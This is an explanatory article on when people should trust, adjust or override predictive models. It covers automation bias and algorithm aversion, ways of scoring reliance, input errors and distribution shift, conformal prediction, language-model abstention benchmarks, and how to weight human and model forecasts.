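# Teaching people when to trust, adjust or ignore a machine prediction, and why algorithms fail on unfamiliar cases

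## What it means to rely on a prediction well

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown from things already on record. Its builders fit it to training data, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, and then run it on new cases. The model takes a list of values, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood results, and produces a prediction, such as a risk score, a sales forecast, an alert or a suggested diagnosis. Doctors, judges, social workers and demand planners all work with such models. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software recommends and a person makes the final decision. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have studied how well people make these decisions and whether teaching can improve them.

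A navigation app, for example, predicts travel time from the phone's position, the destination, the time of day and the speed of traffic along the route. If it predicts 25 minutes to the station, a driver can accept that figure and leave 25 minutes before her train. She can adjust it to 35 if she knows that a school on the route is holding its sports day. Or she can ignore it if the map shows her car on the wrong side of the river, because the prediction is then for a different journey. The sports day is private information, something relevant that the person knows and the model lacks. The misplaced car is an input error, a difference between the value a model receives and the true value. Any decision that departs from what the app recommends is an override.

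### Relying too much and too little

Calibrated reliance means relying more on predictions that are more likely to be right. Reliance is a behavior, trust is an attitude, and people can have one without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

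Overreliance is following a wrong prediction when one could have done better. Underreliance is rejecting a prediction that is right, or better than one's own judgement. The driver overrelies if she notices the car on the wrong side of the river but still plans around the 25-minute prediction. She underrelies if the app correctly warns of a jam and she ignores it because she has driven that road for years.

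Much of the worry about overreliance concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without weighing evidence against it. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose on the screen even though the patient's chart rules it out. It also leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs that the software failed to flag.

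Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are.

### Aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants had later performed. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was the better choice in every study, yet people who had watched it perform chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts,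 83% saw the model beat the human. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference was too small to be conclusive. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it every time, while seeing a human's larger errors mostly didn't change their confidence in the human.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were told that the answer was 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half were told that the figure came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged earlier guesses. The experiment measured "weight on advice", the distance a person moves divided by the distance between the first guess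 and the advice. Someone who starts at 143, hears 163 and moves to 152 has given the advice a weight of 9/20, or 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 for people told that the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those told that it came from other people. Academic researchers asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected the reverse.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm fail, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. Expertise also affected how people used advice. When 70 American national-security professionals made forecasts, they discounted advice from every source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than members of the public.

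People are also more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that only 32% of people chose a model whose forecasts they could not change, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Those who chose the adjustable model moved its forecasts by less than five percentiles on average. The option to adjust improved accuracy because it kept people close to a model they would otherwise have abandoned.

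MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a later analysis of 163 studies, in which people favoured AI only where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, so they often resist it in medical diagnosis. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe the resistance as changing rapidly and often an artifact of how researchers study it, which is a good reason not to treat the 2015 and 2019 figures as current.

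Relying on predictions well means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. This can't be judged from whether a person likes or dislikes algorithms, because that attitude changes how many predictions they accept overall, both right and wrong.

### Scoring reliance case by case

Researchers who study reliance usually record the answer a person gives alone, the advice the person then sees, and the person's final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this kind of procedure. If only two answers are possible and the person's first answer differs from the advice, exactly one of them is right. The person can then keep their answer or switch, so there are four possible outcomes.

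Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, each sort 300 patients into urgent and not urgent with the help of a model. Each at first disagrees with the model about 100 patients, and the model is right in 60 of those cases.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the model | 54 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance | 6 | 24 |
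| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance | 34 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance | 6 | 24 |

Both nurses follow the advice 60 times in 100, so a manager who looked only at acceptance rates would see no difference between them. But Ana gets 88 answers right and Ben gets 52. Ben accepted 60% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, as he would be expected to if he had chosen at random. He would have got 60 answers right by accepting all the advice.

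Schemmer and colleagues express such results as two ratios. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where a person starts out wrong and the advice is right, and it is the share in which they adopt the advice. Ana scores 54/60, or 0.90, and Ben scores 0.60. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where a person starts out right and the advice is wrong, and it is the share in which they resist the advice. Ana scores 34/40, or 0.85, and Ben scores 0.40. A perfect score is 1 on both. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so nobody can do well on both by generally trusting or generally distrusting the model.

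A gap like the one between Ana and Ben can arise with other numbers too. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show that if a model is right 70% of the time and a user follows 70% of its recommendations, the user's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A user who cannot tell good recommendations from bad should expect 58%, and cannot expect to beat the model no matter how many recommendations they follow.

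So far, real people have resembled Ben more than Ana, and have strongly favoured their own first answer. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. Person and model disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the model's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. That is a gap of 14 percentage points, compared with 75 for Ana and zero for Ben. Because the model was right more often than wrong when the two disagreed, these figures imply roughly five errors of underreliance for each error of overreliance.

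The difficulty of the cases does not seem to explain all of that reluctance. Berger's team found that in the same kind of disagreement, a second person who had never seen the advice independently reached the model's right answer 71% of the time.

These experiments have limitations. Berger's team had to infer some of the first answers from groups who worked without advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked to answer before seeing advice can anchor on their first answer, and that many workplaces never ask for one. On a ward where the score is on the screen from the start, overreliance could well be more common than these experiments suggest. The experiments are also likely to miss omission errors, because a person who must answer before seeing any advice has already had to look at the case.

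Schemmer and colleagues leave out of the measure any case where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell which one the person relied on. If Ana thinks a patient is urgent and the model's output is also "urgent", her final answer of "urgent" could rest on either. In the example, this removes 200 of the 300 patients, including any whom the nurse and the model both got wrong. The advice may have done harm in those cases by making a mistaken nurse more confident.

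Not all studies measure reliance this way. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten use the two ratios. Another ten use an older scheme, in which accepting wrong advice counts as overreliance even if the person had already made the same mistake. The remaining two use a scheme that names each of the eight possible sequences separately. Papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

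All of these schemes score a decision in hindsight, by whether the prediction turned out to be right. If a nurse accepts a prediction that had a 90% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, they count this as overreliance, even though her decision was sensible. It takes many cases to show whether she accepts predictions more often when the model is more accurate.

### What a user has to go on

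Calibrated reliance requires some way to distinguish good predictions from bad ones beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn, from random errors, which follow none. If all of a model's errors were random, judging case by case would not help. A person should then accept every prediction from a model that does better than they do on average, and none from a model that does worse. User training, which teaches people to work with a model, can therefore improve calibrated reliance only where the errors have a pattern.

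Many models give a probability with their output, which can help people decide how much to rely on it. Probability calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if rain forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Probability calibration describes the model, whereas calibrated reliance describes the person's behaviour. A user who knows that the probabilities are well calibrated can rely more on a 95% prediction than on a 55% one. But well-calibrated probabilities can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning has perfect probability calibration but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

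Probability calibration can also fail when a model is used on cases unlike those it was checked on. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to develop a model and the cases it is used on now, and it takes several forms.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome does not. For example, analysts might use a model fitted on mild summers to forecast ice-cream sales during a heatwave. Customers respond to heat as they always have, but the model was fitted on data with few hot days.

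In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but each looks the same as before. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which may later diagnose too much dengue and miss colds and influenza. The paper also repeats a well-known calculation about mammograms. If a test detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. If 10% of the women screened had cancer, the figure would be 47%. In the paper's small experiment, 46 people sorted fictitious patients into cold, influenza and dengue, and their reliance was less well calibrated when the model was trained on data with too many dengue cases.

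In concept shift, the same inputs go with different outcomes than before. For example, after a rival opens next door, a shop that used to sell 400 ice creams on a hot Saturday sells 200. This is the hardest kind of shift for a user to spot from the screen, because every input looks ordinary.

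## Why a model cannot check its own inputs or recognise every unfamiliar case

An input error can look as ordinary on the screen as a concept shift. In an invented example, a hospital's model uses age, pulse and C-reactive protein (CRP), a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation, to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate within a day. The database records CRP as 0 when the level is too low to measure. One night the laboratory feed fails, and the software that prepares the data also enters 0 for every missing CRP.

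Carl and Dina are both 70 and have a pulse of 88. Carl's CRP is too low to measure. Dina's is 180 milligrams per litre, which suggests a serious infection, but the result never reaches the ward's records. The model receives (70, 88, 0) for both patients and outputs a risk of 4% for each. That is about right for Carl, but the model would have output 30% for Dina if it had received her true CRP.

Let x be a patient's true values and x′ the recorded ones. The model is a function f, and it computes f(x′), not f(x). Carl and Dina differ in x but share the same x′, and a function gives one output for each input, so they must get the same f(x′). They must also get the same result for anything else the software calculates from that row of data, including a confidence score or an alarm for unusual patients. A larger model might output 3% or 6% instead of 4%, but it would still give both of them the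 same number. If the model has some randomness built in, they get the same odds of each output.

Refitting the model on newer data wouldn't separate Carl and Dina either. Suppose the fault goes on for months, and the hospital collects 1,000 patients with the row (70, 88, 0). Of these, 800 are like Carl, and 4% of them (32) deteriorate. The other 200 are like Dina, and 30% of them (60) deteriorate. A model refitted on these patients would output 9.2%, more than twice Carl's risk and less than a third of Dina's. It would be perfectly calibrated for that row, since 92 of the 1,000 patients do deteriorate.

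The argument applies to a fixed set of inputs, so a check can still use information from outside that set. Dina's nurse, for example, can telephone the laboratory. Engineers can also give the software more inputs, but the same argument then applies to the larger set.

### What input checks catch

Four common checks would each catch some errors at the invented hospital and miss others.

| Check | An error it exposes | An error that passes |
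|---|---|---|
| Range check: reject values outside set limits | A potassium level of 0, which no living patient has | A CRP of 0, which is normal in a healthy patient |
| Missing-value flag: note that no result arrived | Dina's lost CRP | Another patient's CRP, filed under Dina's name |
| Redundant inputs: compare values that usually agree | A CRP of 0 beside a very high white-cell count | A CRP and a white-cell count that both came from the wrong patient |
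| Second source: look the value up elsewhere | A result that the laboratory has and the ward lacks | A mislabelled blood tube, which makes both records wrong |

A plausible false value can pass all of these checks. Stricter checks would raise more false alarms, because some true values are unusual. A patient whose white cell count and CRP really do disagree would set off the third check, and staff who see many such alarms may stop looking at them.

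Even when the software sets the missing-value flag before filling in the 0, the flag's meaning depends on how doctors order tests. They order tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing result is a clue to the patient's condition. Modellers often discard such clues because ordering habits vary between hospitals and change over time. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested that practice on intensive-care records in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They used laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict later deaths, fitting their models on patients admitted on weekdays and testing them on patients admitted at weekends, when ordering habits differ. A model that also represented which of 21 tests staff had ordered, and when, held up better on the weekend patients than models that left this information out.

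So a flag is useful. But in the training data it marked only patients whose doctors hadn't ordered the test, and after a feed failure it also marks patients like Dina, whose doctor did order it. If patients without the test tended to be healthier in the training data, the flag could lower Dina's score.

Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe how they watch for faults in Control Tower, their model for predicting which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care. The model has 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four team members take monthly turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which usually takes five to ten minutes. The dashboard compares the past two weeks of risk scores and inputs with the training data. It also tracks the share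 of missing values and the number of predictions per day, since a day with none probably means something has broken.

On this dashboard, the team noticed a gradual decline in troponin tests, which detect heart damage, but they had to find the cause themselves. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that did not exist in the training data, and the team solved the problem by linking the new code to the old input. Most of the other faults in their log were even more mundane, such as an unannounced server reboot, an expired certificate and a nightly database update that ran late.

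Faust's team also decided in advance what to tell the clinicians. If scores are a day old, clinicians see a yellow notice and can decide for themselves whether to use the tool. If an input is missing, they see a red notice with instructions not to use the tool until the team has fixed the problem. These notices cover faults large enough to show up in two weeks of data. One patient's wrong CRP would not stand out among the 80,000 daily predictions, and only somebody who knew the patient would be likely to catch it. Some faults go unnoticed for a long time even though they affect many people, as happened with the database behind a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

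### When the records are right and the world has changed

A model can also go wrong on perfectly accurate records. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y can be written as P(x) P(y|x), where P(x) is the mix of inputs and P(y|x) is the chance of each outcome for given inputs. Covariate shift changes only P(x). Concept shift changes P(y|x), and is called "pure" if P(x) stays the same. The same distribution can also be written as P(y) P(x|y), where P(y) is how common each outcome is and P(x|y) is the mix of inputs found with each outcome. In this form, label shift changes only P(y).

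One medical example of concept shift is a new treatment that alters how a disease progresses (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026, *dashi*). COVID-19 also caused concept shift at some hospitals, because it gave many patients fevers unrelated to bacterial sepsis.

The table uses an invented online clothes shop to show how each shift affects a model's predictions. The shop wants to predict which orders customers will return. Its model has one input, whether the customer ordered the same garment in two sizes. In the training data, customers returned 80% of two-size orders and 5% of one-size orders, and the model outputs those two figures. Each row covers 1,000 orders.

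| Situation | Two-size orders (share sent back) | One-size orders (share sent back) | Returns predicted | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 (80%) | 800 (5%) | 200 | 200 |
| Covariate shift | 500 (80%) | 500 (5%) | 425 | 425 |
| Label shift | 350 (91%) | 650 (12%) | 313 | 400 |
| Concept shift | 200 (80%) | 800 (15%) | 200 | 280 |

The covariate shift comes from an advertising campaign that attracts more customers who order two sizes. The label shift comes in January, when more people order clothes just to try them on. Returns double from 200 to 400, but four-fifths of them are still two-size orders. The concept shift begins when the shop offers to collect returns from the doorstep. People's orders don't change, but they send back one-size orders three times as often.

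A manager who watched only the inputs would worry about the covariate shift and miss the concept shift. In the covariate shift, two-size orders rise from 20% to 50% of the total, but the predictions are still correct. In the concept shift, two-size orders stay at 20% of the total, but there are 80 unplanned returns.

Covariate shift is harmless here only because the training data included many orders of both types. If customers began ordering five sizes at once, the model would have no similar cases to base its prediction on. The ice-cream forecast in a heatwave has the same problem.

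### What a confidence score refers to

The shop's model outputs 5% for a one-size order both before and after doorstep collection begins. That figure is still a fair summary of similar orders in the training data, but a model's predicted probability applies to a new case only if P(y|x) has stayed the same. Recent calibration checks can support that assumption only for the period they cover.

Many classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, have a further weakness. They give each category a score z and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

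probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

These probabilities always add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier can choose between cold, influenza and dengue, and its scores for a patient are 1, 6 and 1. Softmax then gives influenza a probability of 98.7%. Suppose the next patient has measles, which is not among the options, and all three scores are 5 points lower, at −4, 1 and −4. The probability of influenza is still 98.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The figure means only that influenza scored much higher than the other two options, which can happen even when none of them fits.

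Out-of-distribution detection is meant to fill that gap. A typical detector measures how far a new case is from the training data and flags the case if that distance exceeds a threshold. It could flag the order for five sizes, and perhaps the patient with measles if the recorded symptoms are unusual enough.

The threshold has to balance missed cases against false alarms. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a day, of whom ten are truly unlike the training data, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the ordinary patients exceed it. If the detector catches eight of the ten, it also flags about 50 ordinary patients, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The model may also predict well for some of the flagged patients, since an unusual case does not always lead to a wrong prediction.

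### Why inputs alone cannot reveal pure concept shift

Tuning such a detector would not let it find the shop's concept shift, because the alarm depends only on x. If P(x) is the same before and after the change, the alarm goes off equally often before and after.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore limits detection without known outcomes to shifts that also change the distribution of inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept shift in two domains and tracked a set of warning measures, including the spread of the scores, the model's uncertainty and disagreement between models. None of the measures changed in any time window.

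Under strict concept shift, a model does not even become less certain on average, because the software calculates its uncertainty from the same inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (November 2026), a paper about models that rank company shares, proves that no way of combining the uncertainty scores detects such a shift better than chance.

These results cover the pure case, but real events often change both factors at once. When a rival opens next door to an ice-cream shop, both the mix of customers and what they buy may change, and a detector can pick up the first change but not the second. We cannot tell from the theorems how often concept shift occurs without any such sign.

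Outcomes reveal the change once they arrive. The clothes shop will see the extra returns within weeks, but a lender may wait many months to learn who defaults, and a bank may not confirm a fraud until a customer complains. Until then, people who have heard about the change from another source, such as the shop's manager, who knows the day doorstep collection starts, have information that the monitoring software lacks.

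### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single forecast, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the range will contain the true value. For example, a planner forecasting weekly sales might want ranges that contain the actual figure 90% of the time.

She takes 99 past weeks that she did not use to fit the model and works out how far each forecast was from actual sales. Then she sorts these errors and picks the 90th smallest, which is 40 units. If the forecast for next week is 300, she gives the range 260 to 340. In general, with n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, she picks the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 99 and α is 0.1, so the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

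The guarantee assumes that the new week and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 weeks is as likely as any other. The new week's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case sales fall inside the range. This works even if the model is bad, but the ranges will be wider.

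Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If a rival opens and weekly sales drop to about 150, the range of 260 to 340 will be wrong nearly every time, even though it is still labelled "90%". The planner can recalculate the range from recent weeks, but she has to collect those sales figures first.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. If one week in ten contains a public holiday, the ranges could be right in 94% of ordinary weeks and 54% of holiday weeks and still be right 90% of the time overall, even though the planner may well care most about the holiday weeks.

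Statisticians can test for exchangeability as the data come in. A conformal test martingale converts the rank of each new case into a p-value between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values spread evenly over that range. The test in effect bets repeatedly that they will not, and growing winnings are evidence that something has changed.

An even spread of p-values does not prove exchangeability, however. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with two bell-shaped variables whose averages can shift by any amount in a certain direction while the p-values stay evenly spread. The example uses the scoring method that is ideal in theory, so a poor choice of score does not explain the failure. A later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Szabadváry, 2026), generalises the result by showing that the test misses any shift that leaves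 the distribution of scores unchanged. In its demonstration, the data switched from handwritten digits to handwritten letters chosen so that their scores matched those of the digits, and the test did not detect the change.

He built these shifts deliberately, so they prove that large changes can escape the test but not that they commonly do. Scoring each case by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one removes the blind spot. However, this requires knowing what the new distribution will be, and a monitoring team rarely does.

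### Separating a changed population from a broken feed

Input errors and distribution shift are hard to tell apart in practice. At the invented hospital, the risk for patients with the row (70, 88, 0) rose from 4% to 9.2% after the feed failed. The relation between true CRP and deterioration never changed, but the rise looks like concept shift.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to tell a real change in behaviour from a fault in the data. Its running example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week the records show much less listening. Subscribers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave and the service would want to refit the model. Or the software may have failed to match listening records to accounts and filled in zeros. In that case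 subscribers are listening as much as ever, and the service would want to repair the data feed.

Existing methods for estimating a model's current accuracy depend on one explanation or the other. Importance weighting is designed for a changed population. It takes older cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble today's. Optimal transport pairs today's cases with older ones and carries over the old outcomes, which suits situations where a fault has altered the records but the people have not changed. Leest's team used both to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and compared the results with an estimate that assumed nothing had changed.

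| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held. When it did not, the method was worse than doing nothing.

The new procedure starts from an older batch of cases with known outcomes and recreates today's conditions in it. First, it uses logs from the data system to measure the fault in today's data. The logs might show that 60% of subscribers' ages are missing and that the software has filled in 33 for each. The procedure then introduces the same fault into the older batch. Next, it reweights the older cases so that the inputs untouched by the fault, such as country, match today's mix of subscribers. Finally, it runs the model on the altered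 batch and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. Running the model again with one fault undone gives an estimate of how much repairing that fault would improve the predictions.

On the streaming data with missing values added, estimates that assumed no change misjudged the model's accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average. Importance weighting was off by 4.9 points and the combined procedure by 3.0. The combined procedure was usually the best method on the other datasets too, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score.

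A twelve-week simulation with five faults showed why the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the link to profiles failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, and a changed code for payment methods was doing more damage. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the procedure did not detect it. The number of subscribers leaving had almost doubled since the week before, for reasons that Leest's team could not establish.

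That miss is consistent with the theory, because the procedure assumes that subscribers with the same inputs are as likely to leave as before and so cannot detect pure concept shift. It can separate a fault from a real change in listening only because the logs record whether the matching worked, which the predictive model never receives. Leest's team also tested the procedure under favourable conditions. They introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified every one. Estimates got worse when the team left some faults unidentified, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a working service.

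### Language models that can decline to answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can reply that they don't know, but how often they do so varies widely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Models have to answer without a search engine or any documents. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it.

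Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines the firm's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not have the right answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In October 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at their maximum effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a drop in OpenAI's rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Knowing more facts does not necessarily make a model better at declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than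 Argon but also had a higher hallucination rate.

Declining also has a drawback. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate means about 2% of its responses were wrong and the remaining half were refusals or partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong. Someone who can easily look things up might prefer Argon, while someone who can easily check answers might prefer Carbon. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of older models, found three that declined about half of its questions. It recommends that a model that declines should at least suggest where to find the answer.

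Admitting ignorance is different from checking a premise. A model may decline to name the capital of an obscure medieval duchy because it cannot recall the name, but if the duchy never existed, the model should say so. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models failed to abstain 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but failed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So a model can miss a false premise because of how a question is worded, even though it would often catch the error if asked about it directly.

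The models in that test were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their results ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The more cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so part of their success came from a general reluctance to answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often today's best models accept a false premise. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure this, because it supplies no background information that could be false.

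A made-up concept is also easier to catch than Dina's missing blood result, because general knowledge can expose it. Medical knowledge alone would not show that her CRP is not 0, since many 70-year-olds have a CRP too low to measure. A language model with access to the laboratory's database could look up the result if someone had set it up to do so or thought to ask. It would then be using a second source, and a mislabelled tube would give both the model and the nurse the wrong result.

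## When a person should override a prediction, in theory

Suppose a demand planner and a model each forecast tomorrow's sales of a product. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many days. The planner's errors have a variance (average squared error) of 400 and the model's 100, so she typically misses by about 20 units and the model by about 10. She wants to combine the forecasts, giving the model's a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w.

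Let H be the variance of her errors and M the variance of the model's. If the two sets of errors are independent, the combined forecast has a variance of w²M + (1 − w)²H, which is smallest when

w = H / (H + M)

The model's weight is therefore the human error variance divided by the sum of both variances. Here it is 400/500, or 0.8. The combined forecast has an error variance of 80 and typically misses by about 9 units, so adding the planner's forecast improves on the model alone, even though her errors are twice as large as the model's.

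In practice the errors are often correlated, because the planner and the model look at the same sales history. If c is the covariance of the errors, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, the best weight becomes

w = (H − c) / (H + M − 2c)

With a correlation of 0.25, the model's weight rises to 0.875. With a correlation of 0.5, it reaches 1, and the planner should ignore her own forecast. Above 0.5, her weight turns negative, so she should adjust the model's forecast away from hers. This is worth trying only if she has a very good estimate of the correlation.

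### Private information

These weights suit two estimates of the same quantity, but private information should be used to adjust the model's forecast. On Friday, the model forecasts sales of 100 units, and the planner knows that a promotion missing from the data will sell 60 more. Her own forecast is 150, made up of 90 ordinary sales and 60 from the promotion. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives 125, but the right answer is the model's 100 plus the promotion's 60, which is 160.

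No other weighting would help, since every weighted average of 100 and 150 lies between them. The formula fails because the model's forecast is biased on promotion days, when it is 60 units too low. The planner should add the full 60, or 30 if the promotion has only an even chance of going ahead. If her own estimate of ordinary sales is informative, she can average it with the model's forecast before adding the effect of the promotion. With the earlier weight of 0.8, ordinary sales come to 98, and adding 60 gives 158.

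On an ordinary Tuesday, the model again forecasts 100 and the planner again thinks 90. Weighting the two equally gives 95, which is worse than the model's forecast. Equal weighting therefore adjusts the forecast too little on Friday and too much on Tuesday. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* uses the term "naïve advice-weighting" for applying the same weight whether or not one has private information. Laboratory experiments suggest that people do average in this way.

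### Counting a fact twice

The planner should add the 60 units only if the forecast doesn't already account for the promotion. If head office has put the promotion calendar into the model's inputs, the forecast is already 160, and her correction makes it 220. The model might also account for the promotion indirectly, if shops place larger advance orders because of it and the model uses those orders as an input. To override well, she has to know what the model already takes into account.

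A person's opinion can overlap with a model's prediction in the same way. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a model uses a scan to estimate that one patient has an 80% chance of having it. No one could make a better estimate from that scan. A doctor who is right 80% of the time reads the same scan and also suspects the disease. If she treats her opinion and the prediction as independent, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But her opinion adds no information to the prediction, so the chance is still 80%. The 94% would be right if she had based her opinion on separate evidence, such as a physical examination.

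Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, tested this effect by combining image classifiers with human answers as if the two were independent. They varied how well calibrated each classifier's probabilities were. On everyday photographs that 145 people had labelled, the best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combined result, because the people and the classifier saw the same pictures. When the researchers used skin lesions and simulated a human who had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, while the classifier had only the image, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined result.

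Economists call treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect". In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out when it makes a person less accurate with a model than without one. They measure overlap as the share λ of the model's evidence that the person already has. If the person and the model are equally well informed, each opinion should get 1/(1 + λ) of the weight it would get if the evidence were independent, which is two-thirds when half of the evidence overlaps. In that case, ignoring the overlap makes the person overconfident but doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, because correcting for it would shrink both opinions by the same factor.

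When the model is weaker than the person, ignoring the overlap in their evidence can make her less accurate than she would be alone. At a 90% overlap, this happens if she takes the model at face value and it has less than 80% as much evidence as she has. Improving a very weak model can even make her less accurate at first, because she then counts more shared evidence twice. The loss is modest, though, at most about one percentage point by the formulas for a person who is right 76% of the time alone and has that overlap with the model. Giving the model too little weight reduces the loss, so some distrust is useful here.

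Kong's team then estimated overlap and trust from an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and workers gave the models little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. Distrust therefore hurt their accuracy more than double counting did. With GPT-4o, they answered 85.1% of questions correctly, and a simulated rule that followed the model more often would have answered 87.7% correctly. But a similar rule lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points. Workers could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, whereas the rule used only the workers' confidence and Llama's past accuracy on each question.

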